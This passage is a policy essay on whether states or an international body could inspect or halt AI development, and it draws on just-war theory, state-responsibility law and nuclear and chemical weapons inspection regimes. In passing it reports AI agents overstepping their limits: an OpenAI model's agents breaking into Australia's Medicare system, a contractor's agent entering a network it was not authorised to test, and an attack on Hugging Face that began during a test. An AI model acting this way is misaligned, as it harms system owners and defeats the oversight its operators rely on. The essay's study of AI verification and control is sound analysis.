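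The UN Security Council could in principle require every state to stop a certain kind of training run. But nine of its 15 members would have to agree, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, could each block any such order, so in practice the Council can bind only states that have neither a veto nor a protector with one.

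### Why foreigners should leave a people alone

The philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known moral defence of this arrangement. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he replied to four critics who accused him of valuing states above people. In his view, a government is only an instrument that citizens use to defend their common life, and a tyranny has no moral claim on their loyalty. But foreigners must presume that a government "fits" its community, because they have no direct experience of the history and loyalties that connect the two. Citizens may rebel against a tyrant or decide that rebellion is too risky, but a foreign army that invades on their behalf takes that decision away from them.

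Walzer imagines that Sweden could put a chemical in Algeria's water that would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, with equal rights for women and no memory of what they had lost. Nobody would die, and the new regime would be better by most liberal standards. He is certain that Sweden should not use it, because Algerians value their own religion and politics, and a foreigner's preference can't override that.

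Little of this applies to a company. Anthropic's employees have not worked out a shared political life over generations, and most could move to a rival. A foreign body that decided how a country used AI in its schools and courts would stop that country's people from governing themselves, but inspectors who read Anthropic's records do not stop anyone from doing so.

Walzer's argument is less help to a state whose model endangers people abroad. It protects how a people arranges its own affairs, but a system that might disable a neighbour's hospitals also concerns the neighbour. Walzer was also writing mainly about armies, and he does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. But in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he allows a state to strike first only if the other side clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited.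 A government that might lose control of a model by accident does not meet the first condition, because it does not intend the injury. On his account, its neighbours could protest, negotiate and perhaps cut off its supply of chips, but they could not bomb its data centre.

### Does an unjust government deserve the same protection?

Two of Walzer's critics thought his theory protected too many governments from intervention. In *Just War and Human Rights* (1980), Luban argued that states owe a duty of non-intervention only to legitimate states. He reasoned that states derive their rights from the rights of human beings, so a government can't invoke sovereignty against intervention if its people have clearly not consented to it. In a rejoinder, *The Romance of the Nation State*, he defended outside action to secure basic rights to safety and subsistence.

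According to a set of lecture notes, *The Terrain of a Global Normative Order* (2003), Charles Beitz values a state's independence only as a means to justice for individuals. Outsiders usually know less about a country than its inhabitants and care less about it, so they tend to make things worse. When there is good evidence that they would make things better, he does not object to them merely because they are outsiders. The notes object that people can have a duty to obey a government that is less than fully just. If its own citizens ought to obey it, foreigners have a poor case for overriding it by force.

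Walzer allows exceptions. Foreigners may help a nation that is fighting to break away from a larger state, intervene in a civil war to balance another foreign power, or stop massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion. He is much more suspicious of an invitation from rebels, because he takes a request for troops as a sign that they lack support at home. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century lawyer, thought instead that such a request showed that the state's unity had already dissolved. Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, adds that it is hard to tell what Walzer means by "fit". Sometimes it is what outsiders must presume, sometimes the standard a legitimate state must meet, and sometimes a fact about states that fail that standard.

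Luban and Beitz explain better than Walzer why states matter, since it is hard to see what a state is for if not its people. But Walzer asks the better question about enforcement, which is who would be allowed to intervene. In practice, it would be the officials of other states. If American officials could inspect any laboratory belonging to an illegitimate government, they would have an obvious interest in finding China's government illegitimate, and Chinese officials could likewise find the American government illegitimate.

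The argument that outsiders know too little to intervene also applies unevenly to AI. A competent foreign engineer can test whether a model writes working attack code, whereas foreigners may badly misjudge whether a people accepts its rulers. The case for outside inspection of a state's most dangerous models is therefore stronger than the case for changing its government. This is also a reason to prefer inspectors from a body that neither rival controls.

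### Whose rights does a company have?

On one view, a company deserves protection for the sake of the people connected with it. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect these people, including shareholders and employees. If inspectors seize a company's secrets, for example, its owners bear the loss.

David Ciepley, a political scientist, argues in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) that government grants a corporation both its legal personality and its managers' authority over everyone inside it. He rejects the idea that a corporation is simply a group of owners acting together, and calls corporations "franchise governments", organised and financed privately but with powers that come from the state. A passage quoted by Washington Monthly describes corporations as hierarchies run on authority, which tends to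 be hidden when they are pictured as free contracts between individuals. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, Ciepley also notes that corporations themselves own most of the means of production. Anthropic's investors, for example, own shares in the company, which itself owns the model weights.

Limited liability supports Ciepley's case. If a model caused $200 billion of damage and bankrupted its developer, shareholders would normally lose only what they had invested, because the law stops victims from pursuing shareholders' houses and savings. The public can reasonably ask for something in return for that protection, and inspection is a modest request.

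A company may have claims of its own even though the state registers it. The state registers marriages too, but it can't search a couple's bedroom whenever it likes. The case for inspection doesn't really depend on Ciepley's theory, because one person who owned a dangerous laboratory outright, without a corporation, would still have to admit inspectors if the law required it. The theory mainly rebuts the claim that inspecting a company is the same kind of intrusion as searching its shareholders' homes.

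### When a company is as powerful as a state

The Tech Portal reported in *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people". Few states have that many citizens, and most could not train such a model. It might therefore seem odd that Anthropic cannot refuse inspectors when even a small state such as Tuvalu can.

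*The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty* distinguishes several meanings of sovereignty, including full membership in a system of equal states and a state's actual capacity. A frontier developer may have great capacity, but it isn't a member of that system. Its power also doesn't give it the moral claim that Walzer makes for a people, because its users can't vote out the board. A company that affects as many lives as a government, without answering to those people, therefore needs more supervision.

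Working for a government doesn't give a company the legal status of a state. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it in California for hacking users' phones. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021 because NSO was a private company and US law gives this immunity only to foreign states and their own agencies. The court would probably reject the same claim from an AI developer with military customers.

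A state-owned laboratory is a harder case because it can be both a commercial seller and an arm of government. Its public chatbot is subject to foreign regulators in the countries where it is sold, but those regulators have no right to enter the laboratory's military wing at home, even if the chatbot and the military wing use the same model weights.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

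If a company's model breaks into a foreign ministry, the victim will want to know whether to complain to the company or to its government. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often apply them. A company's act counts as the state's if:

- the law gives the company some governmental power, such as running a prison, and it was using that power;
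- the company was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- the state later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own.

Acts of the army or a ministry always count when they act in that capacity, even if they exceed their orders.

Funding or ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a group's conduct. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the Court did not hold it responsible for their crimes against civilians because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the crimes occurred. The Commission took a similar view of state-owned companies. A state is responsible for such a company's conduct if it uses its control to bring about a particular result, but not merely because it holds the shares.

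Under these rules, the OpenAI model's break-in at Australia's Medicare system was not an act of the United States, since no public evidence suggests that the US government told the company to do it. The United States could still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania liable after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. To rely on that rule, Australia would need to show that American officials knew what OpenAI's agents were doing.

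Autonomous agents make the rule on instructions harder to apply. Suppose an army hires a company to test a foreign network with the owner's permission, and the company's agent breaks into a second network on its own. Under the Commission's commentary, responsibility depends on whether the break-in was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A lawyer could argue that entering nearby systems is a normal risk of using these agents, especially after the summer of 2026, and that the army therefore accepted it. If soldiers had run the agent themselves, the army could hardly avoid responsibility.

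### Exemptions for the government's own AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. If a police force borrows a military system to watch a demonstration, the Act applies to that use because the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes. Governments get no general exemption for AI in welfare offices, courts or policing, although each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its public bodies.

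Under the text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk would not include a risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan repeats the exclusion without giving a reason. An emergency order depends on a catastrophic risk, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use one to stop a company's model over the Pentagon's lawful use of it. The exclusion does not cover the model itself, so the Secretary could still act if the same model was about to help criminals. Risks from unlawful federal activity would also count, but someone would first have to decide that the activity was unlawful.

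The bill might not cover a government laboratory at all. It applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a laboratory that trained a model only for the army could argue that it isn't one.

There are sensible reasons for military exemptions. A published risk report on a military model could help an enemy, and a civilian regulator with the power to suspend the army's systems could interfere with a war. But these are reasons for secrecy and a different inspector, not for thinking that a model is less likely to escape its developer's control when soldiers are in charge of it.

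The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but the US government largely left oversight of its nuclear weapons plants to the department that ran them. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the company that operated it, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had already created a separate safety board for such plants in 1988. The board can enter the plants, demand information and make recommendations, but it can't order a plant to close.

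A dangerous system becomes harder to inspect when a government takes it over, though mostly for foreigners. Suppose the United States bought Heron and its developer for military use only. The European Commission would lose its access to the weights and could no longer threaten a fine. Inside the United States, congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general could still investigate, and they have security clearances that METR's researchers may lack. But all of them are part of the government that wants to use Heron. A body like the nuclear safety board, with cleared experts and also the power to suspend testing, which the nuclear board never had, would be better than a blanket exemption.

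### One country's order, every country's users

A state can usually control companies on its own territory, and in June that power was enough for Washington to remove a service worldwide. As worded, the order covered even the British government's testers, who had worked with Anthropic before the launch. In India, Anthropic had been discussing access to the earlier Mythos Preview with a handful of organisations but had not yet provided it, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI*. Nothing public suggests that Washington consulted either country first.

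Those governments had little legal ground for complaint. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court found that the United States did not break the rule against intervention when it cut aid and sugar imports and then imposed a trade embargo. A state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. The embargo was still unlawful because it breached the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce. A government that objected to the June order would have needed a similar promise. World Trade Organization rules on services offer little help, since they mainly govern how a country treats foreign services entering its own market, and they make an exception for essential security interests.

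Other states have successfully resisted an American order. In 1982 President Reagan barred European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they were American-owned or used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this broke international law. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and a Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of an American firm to deliver its goods. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

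The Europeans could resist because the factories were in Europe and belonged to companies under their own law. In June, by contrast, the US government gave its order to an American company about a model that the company controlled from the United States. An EU statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it lists particular American measures against Cuba and Iran. Foreign regulators could stop Fable 5 in their own markets, but they had no power to keep it running there.

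In later work, Luban tentatively proposes that sovereignty should include a responsibility to humanity, under which governments must consider people outside their borders, particularly when peace is at stake. On this view, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable 5, since a serious jailbreak would threaten foreigners too. But it should have considered how the shutdown would affect defenders abroad, warned allied governments and told them what evidence it had. No court would enforce such a duty, but meeting it would have taken only a few telephone calls and given other governments less reason to suspect a "kill switch".

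A state that doesn't want to rely on courtesy has to secure its access before an emergency. It could negotiate a treaty that guarantees notice and continued access for hospitals and power companies, or pay a developer to keep a copy of the weights on servers in its own territory. The second option would give the state physical control of the copy, as the Europeans had over their factories. But the weights would first have to leave the United States, and export law applies to them far more clearly than to a chatbot's answers.

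## Could an international body inspect or halt AI development?

No international body can currently enter a data centre or order a training run to stop. Governments have created international inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and most proposals for an AI equivalent borrow from one or both. The inspectors' rights come from treaties that states chose to join.

### Declarations and visits under the nuclear treaty

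The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's standard terms are in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state first declares all the nuclear material the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month.

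Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements. If a fuel plant's books show 1,000 kilograms of uranium and the inspectors find 990, the IAEA has to establish whether the 10-kilogram difference is due to measurement error or theft.

The IAEA normally gives a week's notice of routine visits, or 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It may make some visits unannounced. On routine visits, inspectors can enter only agreed parts of a site, and they may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. The state can also reject individual inspectors.

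This system worked only for places a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a network of secret nuclear facilities, some of them at a research centre the IAEA already visited. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors therefore approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that gives inspectors broader access. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state must also declare its nuclear research, its plans for the next ten years and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site, and can take samples that reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 141 states with one in force in March 2023.

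IAEA inspectors who suspect cheating report to the agency's Board of 35 member states. If the IAEA can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board may refer the matter to the UN Security Council after giving the state a chance to provide reassurance. Under older rules reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the IAEA cannot ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board explicitly decides to do so.

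A binding order to halt has to come from the Security Council. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions when Iran did not, but Iran kept enriching. North Korea refused an IAEA request to inspect two suspicious sites in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors gave years of warning in both cases, but the Council could not make either government stop.

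### Chemical weapons inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further in one respect. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any declared or undeclared place in another member's territory. The Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires the accuser to supply the information behind its suspicion. The request goes to the head and the 41-state Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspection.

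The Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires 31 votes, three quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. In the Security Council, by contrast, one permanent member can block action.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for an undeclared site:

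| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after landing | The state has brought the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours after landing | The state has let the team in |
| 84 hours after the inspection begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

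Once the team is inside, "managed access" lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random. If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused several of breaking the treaty. A government that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence, may face a challenge in return, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

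These rules would work badly for AI. The accused state could have five days between learning which site will be inspected and having to let inspectors in. A chemical plant would be hard to dismantle in that time, and doing so would probably leave residue, but an AI developer could send a model's weights abroad over the internet and wipe its servers in an afternoon. The exit checks also exclude staff and their private cars, so an engineer could carry the weights out on a portable drive. If the company were allowed to log off its computers, inspectors would have almost nothing to examine. An AI treaty would need much shorter notice, or monitors already stationed on site.

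### How a treaty reaches a private company

A treaty binds the states that join it, not their companies, so each state has to pass a law giving the inspectors access. The Australian Government (1994) did this with an act that covers warrants, challenge inspections and managed access, and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment.

The United States implements the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask the owner for consent to inspect, which the owner may refuse for any reason or no reason. If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so a judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

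Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules, and China demanded an inspection of a Texas data centre rented by the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that can attack a power grid. If the developer refused consent, the US government would have to persuade a judge to allow the inspection, with whatever evidence China was willing to share. China might withhold evidence gathered by a spy inside the company. The existing treaty addresses part of this problem by letting a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches, provided that it doesn't use them to hide a violation.

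The 1998 Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty allows a state to restrict access for that reason but not to refuse it entirely. If the president turned the inspectors away from Heron's data centre, the United States might break the treaty without the developer breaking any American law.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to apply these models to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless developers learn to control it first, later published a much more detailed draft. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes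 a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades.

The limits use the total number of calculations in a training run, and the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
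| Training a new model with less than 10²² | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |

The ban's threshold is one hundredth of the amount of computation that brings a developer under California's SB 53. The ban would rule out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, but companies could keep using their existing models.

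The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But a hundred such groups working together could do it in about two weeks. The draft therefore counts linked groups as one, although inspectors would first have to discover the links. The same 16 chips would pass 10²² calculations in about 15 days, so a small company could also avoid the approval rule without anyone noticing.

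Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the 16 chips could do in under two months what would have taken them four years. The draft therefore also bans some research, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. Many scientists would find a research ban harder to accept than a limit on chips, but without the ban, the chip limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers.

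The largest training runs would be illegal from the start, so nobody would have to order each one halted. A technical body would supervise the rest. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would sit above that body and approve challenge inspections. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft would apparently let either country block inspections of its own laboratories. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this by denying the accused state a vote.

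If a state refused to comply, the others could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would have little reason to accept the plan's decades of restrictions on research.

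### What a large data centre reveals

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment, and the few companies that make advanced chips can report who buys them. This evidence shows where someone could train a large model, but not what the chips are being used for.

| Activity | Visible from outside | Needs inspectors or insiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a large data centre | Construction, power supply and chip deliveries | Who uses the chips, and for what |
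| Training a frontier model | Heavy use of electricity | How large the run is and what the model can do |
| Using a model internally | Some use of electricity | What the model's agents are doing |
| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Almost nothing | Access to the particular computer |
| Inventing a better algorithm | Publications and hiring | What researchers are working on |

Even training a model and serving customers can be hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so much of the computing work is producing answers, as it is when serving customers.

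Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check training runs more closely. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were running a secret job, a sample of 44 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one that was running it. But the method fails if the developer can forge snapshots or has chips that inspectors don't know about.

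Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), propose combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several independent checks. They caution that engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices.

Even perfect monitoring of training would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because it began during a test. To prevent such incidents, a treaty would also have to cover companies' internal use of AI, and inspectors would need to see what agents are doing as well as how much computation they use.

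### Where governments stand

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The September announcements gave neither country a right to inspect the other's developers or stop their models. The channel could still be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, because a quick explanation might prevent officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

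Neither of the UN's two AI bodies can inspect a developer or order a halt. Its scientific panel of 40 experts assesses evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others discuss policy. The General Assembly limited both to non-military matters.

National AI institutes also work together in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no power over developers.

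### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways that would make inspection easier. Few companies can make them, large quantities are hard to hide, and inspectors could compare a country's records with the chips they count. Nuclear inspection also shows that rival states can let foreigners into sensitive plants without revealing all their secrets.

A model's weights are much harder to account for than uranium, because someone can steal a copy and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Uranium enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip that has trained a banned model may look the same as one used only for translation, unless a reliable record survives.

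The rules would also need to be revised far more often than those for nuclear inspections, because the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall every year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since inspections began.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept nuclear inspections. They have volunteered some facilities, on their own terms. Britain's agreement with the IAEA, for example, lets it remove facilities from its list at any time for national security reasons (UK Government, 2018). An AI treaty with the same exemption would not require inspections in the two countries with the leading developers.

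The chemical weapons treaty is a better model in this respect because it gives no member a permanent exemption. But it bans weapons that most governments were willing to give up. Governments want advanced AI for medicine, business and war, so they would give up far more under a treaty restricting it and would have a stronger reason to cheat.

### The legitimacy of a world regulator

A company that dislikes its government's rules can move abroad, and customers in one country can buy a service that another has banned. Neither could escape a body able to halt AI everywhere. If that body imposed a ban by mistake, there would be no country without the ban to compare against. Its members could also abuse their power by letting their own armies use advanced models while denying them to everyone else.

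Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because the first company to build a controllable superintelligence could give immense power to between one and ten people. This is a serious argument for preventing that outcome, but it doesn't show that a council of two governments would use its own power well. The American and Chinese vetoes would protect those two countries from each other, but would do little to protect anyone else if the two governments agreed.

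In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to give a global institution the right to rule, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states may have no real choice about joining. They look instead for the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives could not, and follow its own stated procedures. Outsiders must be able to get enough information to challenge it.

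The MIRI draft would have difficulty meeting the first of these tests. Only two governments would initially sit on the Council, one of them undemocratic, so Japan, India and Brazil could join the agreement without getting a vote on it. The draft would also deny states that had not agreed to it the right to own large groups of AI chips, and would allow members to disrupt those states' work. A larger council that included several democracies would have a better claim to decide for others, but more vetoes would slow it down.

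Openness would be difficult too. The IAEA's standard agreement generally forbids the agency to publish what it learns from inspections, to protect industrial secrets. AI inspectors would have another reason for secrecy, because a report on a dangerous training method might teach others to use it. Scientists from states without a seat on the council could read the full reports in confidence and publish their conclusions. This would let outsiders check the council's decisions without spreading the method.

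Buchanan and Keohane suggested another safeguard in a 2004 article on preventive war. States that wanted to use force against a future threat would have to accept an impartial review afterwards, and would pay if the threat proved unfounded. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to emergency halts. A state that demanded a halt would help compensate the developer and its users if inspectors later found no danger. This would give governments a reason to check their evidence before asking for one.
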